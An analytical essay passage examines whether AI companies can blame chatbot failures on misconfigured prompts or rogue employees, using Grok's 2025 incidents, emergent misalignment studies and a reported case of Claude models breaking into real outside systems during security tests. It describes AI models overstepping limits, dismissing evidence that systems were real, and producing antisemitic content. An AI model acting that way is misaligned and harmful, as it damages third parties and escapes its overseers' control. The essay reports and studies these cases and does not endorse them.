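These results make it plausible that a developer could change one thing and get broadly bad behavior that nobody there wanted. But they help companies less than they might seem to, partly because the effect is no longer a surprise. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, and only two, both very large, showed the effect consistently. The bad behavior appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model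 had learned about the task. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call the effect an avoidable product of too much training.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is partly predictable. A model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could predict its scores on them afterward. So a developer who said in early 2025 that nobody could have foreseen emergent misalignment had a better excuse than one who says so now.

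Another limitation is that most of these experiments changed the model's weights, while companies that offer the error explanation usually blame a prompt or code. Schreiber and Goldstein summarize the closest evidence, from Afonin and colleagues (2025), who put the bad examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Examples from medicine and security produced misaligned replies 2% to 17% of the time, but insecure code produced none. This limitation would not apply if a company blamed its training, but the company could then no longer claim that the fault was not in the model.

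### How far wording moves political answers

Research on how prompts affect models' answers to political questions has produced mixed results. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), researchers asked models to vote for or against parliamentary motions, then reworded the request without changing its meaning, for example by reordering clauses or substituting synonyms. Smaller models occasionally switched sides, while larger ones such as GPT-4o-mini were highly stable. The models' overall political leanings stayed the same under every wording.

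Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tried several prompting techniques and found that these shifted the models' positions on some political issues but not on others, such as the blockade of Qatar. Among the models they examined, Grok-3-mini's positions shifted the least. On issues that involved countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in. An English-speaking team might never notice this effect in its own tests.

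Giving a model a persona has a larger effect than rephrasing a question. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), personas shifted the political orientation of every model tested, and the larger models shifted most. The paper concludes that a political score obtained by prompting depends on the interaction and does not directly measure a fixed property of the model.

These findings are compatible because a persona changes the instruction, while a synonym does not. Larger models are good at both recognizing that two phrasings mean the same thing and following new instructions. We should therefore be skeptical if a company says that harmless rephrasing reversed a leading chatbot's politics. A new instruction about role or tone is a much more plausible cause. xAI gave an explanation of this kind in July 2025, when Grok's account on X blamed an instruction to follow the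 tone and context of users' posts (Willison, 2025).

A configuration error is a weaker excuse when the meaning of the instruction plausibly explains the output, because someone who read the instruction carefully before release had a chance of predicting the result. "Adopt the persona of a furious partisan" explains a partisan rant very well, so nobody could claim to be surprised by one. A company's defense is strongest when the instruction looked innocent on its own, like the one that told the city's chatbot to match the tone of residents' posts.

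### When the misconfiguration was only part of the cause

A real configuration fault can still leave much of a failure unexplained. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

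Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably," that the real systems were part of a simulation. Like the argument's second premise, this judgment places the fault in the set-up and treats the model as merely misled.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also added a fourth incident. The company still said that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. But it now called the models' behavior misaligned, because the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm in order to finish a task.

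Experiments were the main reason for the change of view. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems had installed it. Researchers reran the model from points in the middle of that incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real damage, but it did not meaningfully change its actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an honest mistake about its surroundings had been the whole cause, gradually correcting that mistake should have made more difference. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, were also much more likely to recognize a real system.

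In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. All three faced the same faulty set-up, so it cannot explain the difference. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models said before acting that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right.

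A chatbot developer could run the same kind of comparison after a political failure by giving the faulty prompt to several models. If all of them produced the same abuse, the prompt would be the most likely cause. If only the developer's own model did, the developer would need to explain the model's training too.

Anthropic also regretted that in July it had made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Its first explanation had relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

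The second premise claims that the fault was in neither the model nor the company's aims. In this case the fault was in the model, but there was no evidence that it was also in the company's aims. The revised assessment does not suggest that Anthropic wanted its models to attack anyone, and the company could not find a single root cause in its training.

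## Was the change unauthorized? Grok in February and May 2025

Twice within three months in 2025, users caught Grok following political instructions that protected Elon Musk or echoed his opinions. Both times, xAI relied on the first premise, that nobody in authority chose the change. It said that whoever wrote the instruction did so without permission. It could not say that the instruction had got there by accident, because somebody had to write it.

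### February: a line about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, and within days the chatbot was embarrassing its owner. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it named Donald Trump first, and it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Igor Babuschkin, the xAI cofounder who led its engineering, called the death-penalty answer a "really terrible and bad failure," as Nolan reports. The company quickly added a line to the system prompt that stopped Grok from answering such questions.

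Then a user who posts as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of a different line, which instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation," according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Finding the line took little skill, as eWeek describes a user who asked Grok to name the biggest disinformation spreader on X and to print all the instructions it was following.

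Babuschkin confirmed on February 23 that the line was real. He said an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and called it "obviously not in line with our values." He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet," and that Musk "was not involved at any point." xAI removed the line once users complained. Babuschkin thought the system was working as it should because users had been able to read the prompt and find the problem.

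Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could really change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's replies leave the answer unclear. He said the employee had not asked for confirmation, but eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder adds that they missed it before a larger update went live. If reviewers approved an update that contained the line, it reached users through the company's normal process, which on Peter French's account of corporate action would make it the company's own act. A defender could fairly answer that a tired engineer who approves two hundred changed lines has not really approved each one, but that makes February look less like an employee breaking the rules and more like reviewers not reading what they approved.

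When The Decoder tested Grok again in April, Grok 2 and Grok 3 both now answered that it was hard to identify the biggest source of misinformation, even after the reporter rephrased the question. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that the company had altered the model in some other way, and when someone called for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." If xAI did soften these answers deliberately, the February employee had wanted much the same thing as the company and had only been clumsy about it. But these were one outlet's tests, and ordinary retraining or new search results could also have made Grok more cautious.

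### May: the "white genocide" replies

On May 13, Musk shared a post about a South African road lined with white crosses, each supposedly representing a murdered white farmer. When X users asked Grok whether this was true, it replied that the crosses represent murdered farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*.

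At about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For several hours that Wednesday, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa almost regardless of the subject. Musk has often promoted this claim, which courts, journalists and human rights groups widely dispute. *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* (DiResta, 2025) describes Grok replying to a video of a kitten playing with drops of water by lecturing on the topic. Grok usually added that the claim was contested. The replies then stopped, and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

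xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting an explanation late on Thursday. It said that an "unauthorized modification" had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic," in breach of the company's internal policies and core values. Its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented," according to the full statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised three remedies:

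- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review and comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

Platformer welcomed the publication of the prompts, as long as xAI kept publishing them. It also called the monitoring team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, but less than two months later Grok was praising Hitler.

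### The Holocaust answer

On the Thursday xAI gave its explanation, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok's reply cited "historical records" for a figure of around six million and condemned the genocide, but it also expressed skepticism about the figure because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives" (The Independent, 2025). The doubt had no basis, since the Nazis kept meticulous records that Germany has preserved (Futurism, 2025).

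Grok later attributed this answer to the same edit, calling the edit a "programming error" of May 14 that had made it question mainstream narratives. But five days after the edit, xAI itself had not clarified whether the two were connected, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder thought a connection possible because the edit had reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives in general.

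Another possible cause is the prompt that xAI published that Thursday. Newsday found that it included the words "You are extremely skeptical" and an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Grok's answer about the Holocaust had described the six million figure as one that "mainstream sources" often cite. If the published instructions caused that answer, xAI could not blame an unauthorized edit, because it had published those instructions as its own.

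An ablation could help separate the two causes. Engineers would ask Grok the question several hundred times with only the unauthorized text in the prompt, then with only the published sentences, then with both. By May 21, Grok was again answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources, but we could infer from this which text was to blame only if we knew exactly what xAI had changed in the meantime.

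### What xAI confirmed and what it only asserted

xAI said much less about May than about February, although the May incident was far more visible.

| Question | February 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the instruction say? | Users extracted the wording and Babuschkin confirmed it | xAI confirmed an edit on "a political topic" but did not give the wording |
| Who wrote it? | A new hire from OpenAI, according to Babuschkin, who gave no name | xAI did not say |
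| What happened to review? | Reviewers missed the change, according to Babuschkin | Someone circumvented review, according to xAI, which did not explain how |
| Was Musk involved? | Babuschkin said no | xAI's statement does not mention him |
| What was the motive? | The employee saw negative posts on X and wanted to help, according to Babuschkin | xAI did not say |

The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok, although many people believe that xAI blamed one in May. VentureBeat quotes Grok telling a user, "Some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission." Newsday also attributed the edit to an employee. In its statement, xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to skip review, which implies that an employee made the edit, but it did not say who. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also did not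 say what had happened to the staff involved.

The wording of the edit is just as uncertain. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that Grok claimed its prompt had told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real," but warns that Grok is not a reliable source. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok said no.

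Gizmodo speculated that xAI had avoided the word "employee" because the culprit might be its owner, Musk, but admitted that it had no proof. The time of the edit neither implicates Musk nor clears him. People joked about how late he stays up, but he was traveling to Qatar with Trump, and it was early afternoon there. VentureBeat listed other possibilities, including a disgruntled employee making a statement and an experiment that went wrong. The result would have suited someone who wanted to embarrass Musk, since Grok repeated his opinions even under pictures of kittens.

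The evidence for the first premise, that no one in charge wanted the change, is therefore modest for February and very weak for May. In February a named executive denied that the owner was involved and gave a plausible account of the motive, though nobody outside the company could check it. In May xAI called the edit unauthorized but did not say that no one in charge had wanted it.

### Why a company can disown a rule-breaker

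An employee's actions do not always express the employer's values. If a bank clerk steals from a customer, and the bank repays the money and fires him, the theft does not show that the bank approves of stealing. Under French's account, xAI could likewise disown both edits if somebody really made them against the rules.

The events of February partly support this defense. xAI had let users read the prompt, admitted that the line was there and removed it quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) gave the company credit for all three in *Grok Grok*, an otherwise scathing blog post. He also observed that Grok had been strikingly willing to criticize Musk before the edit, which suggests that nobody had succeeded in training it to flatter him. Adding a line to the prompt would also have been a poor way for a leader to get lasting protection from his own chatbot, because any user could display it.

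xAI's removal of the line is only weak evidence that the company disapproved of it. Babuschkin said that xAI reverted it "once people pointed out the problematic prompt," and by then keeping it would have hurt the company badly. A company that secretly liked the line would have deleted it just as fast. The removal would be much stronger evidence if someone at xAI had found the line and deleted it before any user complained.

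### Edits that seem welcome

Critics can accept that one person acted alone and still hold the company partly responsible, because it decided who could edit the prompt, whom to hire and which behavior to reward.

On Babuschkin's account, a recent hire in February could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner and the president without talking to anyone senior. Mowshowitz argued that the new employee's unfamiliarity with the culture was no excuse, because letting such people push out a new system prompt by themselves was part of that culture. A company that blames a newcomer for not having absorbed its culture was relying on that culture, rather than on access controls, to prevent such changes.

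Babuschkin's account of the motive creates a further problem. He said the employee saw negative posts and thought the line would help, but it could help only if xAI wanted fewer answers of that kind. A newcomer had some reason to think so, because only days earlier xAI had dealt with the death-penalty answer by adding a sentence to the prompt. Hiding another answer that embarrassed Trump may have looked like more of the same work. The official line covered a type of question, whoever the answer might name, while the employee's line protected two particular men. That difference was important, but nobody seems to have explained it to the employee beforehand.

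Mowshowitz calls this "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent," which means doing what you think the boss wants before he asks. He suspected that the employee had absorbed the culture well. Gizmodo raised a similar possibility for May, that workers may have seen Grok contradict Musk about the crosses and adjusted it to favor him. It also recalled that in 2023, after President Biden's Super Bowl post drew 29 million views and Musk's only 9 million, Musk flew to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to the algorithm. Users then saw a flood of his posts. An employee who knew that story could reasonably conclude that Musk would welcome a change that helped him.

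The weakness of this explanation is that critics can offer it whenever an edit suits a famous boss, even though employees of a scrupulous owner can misread him too. To show that xAI's signals were to blame, a critic would need evidence of what staff heard and saw, such as a manager praising a similar edit or complaining in a group chat that Grok was being unfair to Musk. Mowshowitz borrowed a useful test of consistency from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who asked people to imagine finding "do not criticize Sam Altman or Joe Biden" in OpenAI's prompt. People should believe xAI's story only as readily as they would have believed OpenAI if it had blamed a new hire from Google.

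Whoever made the May edit, xAI had less excuse for failing to stop it than in February, because it now knew that a political instruction could reach the public without anyone senior noticing. Running that risk in February may have been only negligent, but running it again without a good reason would be reckless. xAI did have a review process for prompts by May. How reckless the company was depends on how hard that process was to get around, which is one of the details it left out. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that if a hidden instruction was the cause, xAI had released it "without sufficient testing."

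### When the owner can overrule the process

Suppose a company has a written rule that a second engineer must approve every prompt edit, and one night a political sentence appears in the prompt without that approval. A hacker may have added it with a stolen password, an engineer with access may have skipped the review, or the owner may have phoned an engineer and told him to add it immediately. The company could truthfully call any of these edits unauthorized because each breaks the rule, even though in the third case the most powerful person in the company chose the words.

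"Unauthorized" thus describes how an edit was made, while the first premise concerns who wanted it. How an edit was made usually indicates who wanted it if the company's owner is bound by the same rules as everyone else, but it may not if he can overrule the process. It then also becomes difficult to say what the process is. A telephone call from him ordering an edit violates the written rules, but if engineers always obey such calls, the company has an unwritten rule that the owner may edit the prompt as he likes.

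A Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee. Grok's reply was that this was doubtful because the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern." The reply is not evidence of what happened, but many people would seriously make the same argument. That argument shows only that an owner doesn't need to hide from his own staff. He may still skip a review because he is impatient, has never heard of it, or would rather not leave a record.

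A company can also call a change unauthorized only after the fact. As far as the public record shows, nobody at xAI called either edit unauthorized until users had noticed its effects. If a manager had found the February line before users did and left it in place, the company would have adopted it without anyone approving it.

xAI could have avoided most of this ambiguity by saying that nobody in its leadership had requested the May edit, known about it or approved it. DiResta proposed a more general solution, under which companies would disclose whenever they adjust a model by hand because of the news, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision. Once a company has to report its executives' edits, calling one "unauthorized" becomes a claim that somebody could show to be false.

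### Volkswagen's "couple of software engineers"

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained a defeat device, software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On October 8, Michael Horn, the head of its American business, testified before a congressional subcommittee. Horn (2015) wrote in *Testimony of Michael Horn* that these events were "fundamentally contrary to Volkswagen's core principles." *VW America* (Kimball, 2015) reports that when members questioned him, Horn said that no board meeting had authorized the software and that "a couple of software engineers" had put it in "for whatever reason."

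Horn had warned the subcommittee that his answers were preliminary. He also speculated that the engineers had faced "pressure in the system" to find solutions and pressure over costs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Volkswagen's US chief testifies he was unaware of emissions cheat*. Representative Chris Collins did not believe a few rogue engineers were responsible. The Washington Times (2015) reported that he told Horn the entire organization was either incompetent or complicit.

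Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies less than two years later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty* (2017). The account in the plea agreement's statement of facts is nearly the opposite of Horn's story. In 2006, supervisors realized that they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell well, and engineers under their direction designed the defeat device. Lower-level engineers objected and took the matter to a more senior supervisor, who decided at a meeting that November to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained how the software worked.

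A grand jury also indicted six executives and employees. One had been head of development for the Volkswagen brand and a member of its management board, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

Horn may still have been right that no board meeting authorized the device. Peter Henning, an expert on white-collar crime whom Kimball interviewed, thought the supervisory board probably did not know the details, although a culture set at the top had likely created the motive to cheat. Even if the board never approved the software, several senior managers below it could have. Similarly, a prompt edit can be unauthorized under the review policy even if somebody important asked for it.

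The comparison with Volkswagen is not good evidence that xAI was lying. Volkswagen's scheme lasted for nearly ten years and required teams of engineers, an outside company and repeated false statements to regulators, so two or three people were unlikely to have managed it unnoticed. One person can edit a prompt in a few minutes, so a story about a lone employee is much more believable for Grok than it was for Volkswagen.

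Such stories sometimes turn out to be true. In November 2017, Trump's Twitter account vanished for 11 minutes, and Twitter blamed a customer support worker who was on his last day in the job. Later that month, a former contractor, Bahtiyar Duysak, told TechCrunch he was responsible and called it a mistake. His confession supported Twitter's story but did not explain why one support worker could take down the president's account.

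A similar confession from an xAI employee would be weaker evidence that the employee acted alone. Duysak was leaving and had no boss to please, whereas both Grok edits favored Musk or repeated his opinions. The company's logs may show whose account changed the prompt at 3:15 that morning, but not whether anyone had asked for the change. To find that out, an investigator would want the messages that xAI's staff sent and received in the hours after Grok contradicted Musk about the crosses.

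## Was old code the cause? Grok in July 2025

Less than two months after the "white genocide" replies, which xAI had blamed on an employee, Grok praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed old instructions that a software update had brought back, and said the problem was "independent of the underlying language model". This is the argument's second premise, that the fault lay in the configuration and not in the model or the company's aims.

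### From Musk's complaints to the posts of July 8

In June 2025, Grok told X users that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR reports that the answer was accurate, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On June 21 he asked X users for claims that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true," which he planned to use in training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some of the replies, including claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines killed millions of people. It is unclear whether xAI trained Grok on any of them.

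On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly." Over the weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect," provided they were well substantiated.

The changes in Grok's answers were soon obvious. It told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025). The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* reports that Grok pointed to Jewish executives when another user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. In June, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, eWeek notes.

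The worst posts came on Tuesday, July 8. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists." Grok wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in left-wing activism, and when a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts prodded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and disabled the account in the afternoon.

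The company's first explanations did not mention old code. On Tuesday it said it trained Grok only to seek the truth and that users' reports helped it "update the model where training could be improved." On Wednesday Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts." He later blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the chatbot, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. These explanations can all be partly true, but the first concerns the model, and by the end of the week xAI said the model was not at fault at all.

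### What xAI said it found

xAI published its full account overnight between July 11 and 12, and *Groks instructies* preserves a copy. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated some code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before a request reaches the model. The update unexpectedly attached a block of deprecated instructions to what Grok read. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account at 3:13 p.m. the next day. Since the code added them, they did not appear in the prompt xAI had published.

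Engineers then ran ablations and identified three "operative lines" in the block:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." xAI did not give this line an effect of its own. It said that the three lines together steered Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances and voice unethical or controversial opinions.
- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." xAI said this made Grok follow the earlier posts in a thread, however unsavory, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.
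- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging," without repeating what the post had already said. xAI again gave no separate effect, but this line best fits its complaint that Grok said outrageous things in order to engage the user.

xAI also said that the lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. This is plausible. If a user posts something hateful and Grok matches the tone, its own reply becomes part of the thread, and the next reply has more hatred to match. This could explain an odd pattern that CBS News reported. Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified the supposed Cindy Steinberg, then resumed its antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. An admission of error would not help much if everything above it in the thread was still abusive.

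The trouble also seems to have been confined to the public account, which is another point in xAI's favor. Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that users could still talk to Grok in a private tab after xAI froze the account. Mowshowitz observed in *No, Grok, No* that by all reports the private version had not gone wrong. If both versions used the same model, the configuration must account for the difference.

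But they may not have used the same model. According to Futurism, a person who had worked closely with Grok models told The Information that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies. The person said that a new version released on X, however, appeared to lack some basic controls that developers usually add after initial training. This anonymous account supports xAI about the underlying model but undermines its claim that only the prompt was at fault.

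The timing also fits xAI's explanation only in part.

| Period (Pacific time) | The published "politically incorrect" line | The deprecated instructions | What Grok posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Absent | Unknown | Claims of "Jewish control" are antisemitic |
| July 6 to the evening of July 7 | Present from Sunday | Not yet attached, according to xAI | Jewish executives dominate the major studios, and critics link this to progressive themes in films |
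| 11 p.m. on July 7 to 3:13 p.m. on July 8 | Present until some point on July 8 | Attached, according to xAI | Praise for Hitler |

The reply about Hollywood came before the update that xAI blamed, so the update could not have caused it. That reply was much milder than the later ones. Grok attributed the idea to critics and "theories", and the user had asked a leading question. The timing therefore suggests that the old instructions made Grok much worse, but that its answers about Jews had changed before the update.

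The published line may not explain the earlier change either. Mowshowitz quotes a user who noticed that the published prompts had not changed when Grok began criticizing the Democrats. xAI updated its public copy by hand, so the copy may just have been out of date. Musk's July 4 improvement could also have changed something other than the prompt.

### What an ablation can prove

If the hateful replies stop when engineers delete the line about tone and return when they restore it, the line was a cause, in the sense that the failure would not have happened under those conditions without it. Because a model's replies vary by chance, the engineers need to run each version many times and compare how often hateful replies appear.

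xAI did not publish any rates. It also did not say which posts it used or which other instructions were in place, so outsiders have its conclusion but cannot assess the experiment. It did say that after deleting the old instructions it simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and confirmed that the problem was gone. This was the right check to make, but it tests the same thing as the ablation, which is whether the failure needed the old instructions.

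Neither test can show that the instructions alone caused the failure. A match lights dry wood but not wet wood, so removing the match or soaking the wood would prevent the fire. In Grok's case, the other conditions included the model's training, the rest of the prompt and the posts in the thread.

Suppose Grok praises Hitler in 30 of 100 runs when its prompt contains both the old line about tone and the new "politically incorrect" line, and in none when either is missing. An engineer who deletes just one of the lines will call that line the root cause, whichever it is. Both lines are real causes, and the company can choose which to announce. xAI's account does not mention the published "politically incorrect" line, although the company had removed it four days earlier.

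Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If two lines have nearly the same meaning, either may be enough to produce the behavior, in which case deleting only one will change nothing. "Not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" are close enough for this to be a concern. To separate their effects, xAI would have had to test Grok with both lines, with each alone, and with neither.

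The word "deprecated" is a reason to doubt that the old instructions were enough to cause this, because deprecated instructions were presumably once in use. The block that came back in July included the lines about extreme skepticism and mainstream media that xAI had published as its own in May. Grok gave some terrible answers in May, but nobody reported it praising Hitler on this scale. If the whole block had run before without that result, something else must have changed by July.

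A larger change to the prompt may have contributed. Wyatt Walls, the user who had exposed Grok's February instruction, wrote after the Hitler posts that xAI had made this change two days earlier. Walls, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said it removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. This could be important because xAI said Grok had become "susceptible to existing X user posts." The old code may have told Grok to imitate those posts after xAI had deliberately removed the warnings about them.

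This argument would fail if the three operative lines had never run together before, or had run together only in a small test. xAI's private code history would show whether either was true.

### The same instructions in another model

Giving other companies' models the same instructions and threads would help show how far Grok's own training was to blame. The test would be easy to run because xAI has published the instructions, but nobody appears to have released results.

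Mowshowitz was "very confident" that adding the published "politically incorrect" line to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything like this. He had a lot of experience with these models but did not report testing this. He also wrote this three days before xAI revealed the old instructions, and a model that ignores an invitation to be politically incorrect might still imitate an abusive thread if its developer tells it to.

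In the closest outside test, New York Times reporters put prompts that xAI had used at various times back into Grok and asked each version 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

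These results partly support xAI, because they show that prompt changes can shift Grok's politics considerably. But they also show that its prompts had an overall political direction, which fits poorly with xAI's claim of an accident. We can't tell from them whether the model mattered, because the reporters tested only Grok and used survey questions instead of abusive threads.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) also used a real xAI prompt, the published one for Grok 4, and created a second version biased toward a conservative Christian worldview. The paper's auditing method, which compares answers to detect such a change, also seemed to work on this long, complicated prompt. A biased instruction can therefore have a measurable effect even when a lot of other text surrounds it. However, the paper's edit stated an ideology, while two of xAI's three operative lines concerned only tone and style.

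Some evidence compares Grok with other models without the July instructions. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested six leading models on the same kinds of antisemitic and extremist material and found Grok the least able to counter it, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford*. This makes it more likely that Grok's training contributed in July. But the league published its results in 2026, after xAI had replaced the model, and it measured how well chatbots rebut hatred, not whether they produce it unprompted.

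Other companies' models can draw on the same underlying material. The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* cites a study of another AI model that often targeted Jewish people even when the prompt had not mentioned them. Those three lines could therefore probably push some other models into antisemitism too, though probably not all to the same degree.

Outsiders could have settled part of this by rerunning the instructions on Grok 3, the model behind the account at the time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) collected conversations from Grok 3 as late as February 2026, but reports that nobody can query it any longer. Repeating the July ablations now depends on xAI having kept the old model. The audit also found that Grok 4.3 took positions on abortion differently from Grok 3, and that outsiders could not tell whether xAI had intended this.

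### Training, prompts and compliant chatbots

Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a shift in training was a more likely cause than a prompt. He said that relying on one system prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric "would be like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape." A developer who wanted to prevent hateful answers, he said, would do so in post-training or at least run a second model to detect hate speech.

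Messing was speaking about the published line before xAI had revealed the others, so his doubt about the cause applies less to the company's final account. His point about safeguards still applies. A well-trained model should refuse to praise Hitler even when instructed to be engaging and match the user's tone, and a filter should catch the reply if the model fails. xAI said on July 8 that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X," which suggests that it previously had no such filter or one that was too weak.

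Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, gave more weight to the prompt. He told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people." But he also pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, so he and Messing disagree less than it seems. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, likewise suspected both a badly worded prompt and new training data. He added a third possibility, that Grok was imitating Musk. Its successor, Grok 4, turned out to search for Musk's posts when forming opinions.

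Training might also have gone wrong by accident. Mowshowitz raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broader bad behavior. If xAI had trained Grok on the "politically incorrect" claims that Musk collected, this could have happened, but there is no direct evidence that it did. If it did, the second premise would be false because the fault would be in the model, but xAI could still say that it never wanted a chatbot that admired Hitler.

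Musk blamed the users as well as the system when he said Grok was "too compliant". He was right about some of them, since neo-Nazis openly competed to get the worst replies. Messing thought this explanation had some merit but did not fully account for the pro-Nazi posts. Observers also found antisemitic comments in threads where users had not obviously asked for them, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*.

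It is hard to know how many of these posts were unprompted. Mowshowitz warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the chatbot read. Earlier posts in a thread might also have been hateful enough for the line about tone to take effect. But in that case Grok would have been copying its surroundings because of an instruction in the company's software, not because the user who received the reply had manipulated it.

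Compliance also depends partly on training, because post-training teaches a model when to refuse. If Grok gave in to users whom other chatbots would have refused, xAI cannot say that the failure was independent of the language model. Private Eye reports that Musk later acknowledged it was "surprisingly hard" to keep Grok from becoming either too woke or MechaHitler. It would not have been so hard if xAI only had to delete some old instructions.

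The old instructions probably made Grok much worse on July 8, and xAI deserves credit for publishing their wording, which it had not done in May. But the ablations could not establish xAI's claim that the model played no part, and Grok's earlier answers and Musk's remarks count against it.

### Somebody wrote the old instructions

"Deprecated" means that xAI had stopped using the instruction, and may have stopped wanting it. Somebody at the company still chose to write the sentence about offending people who are politically correct. The update was an accident in Austin's sense, since the public saw something the engineers didn't intend, but it explains only why the sentence returned.

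xAI could reply that people and companies change their minds, and that retiring an instruction is good evidence that they have. If a newspaper drops a columnist and a software fault reprints one of his old articles, readers should not assume that the editors still agree with him. They might even think better of the paper for having dropped him.

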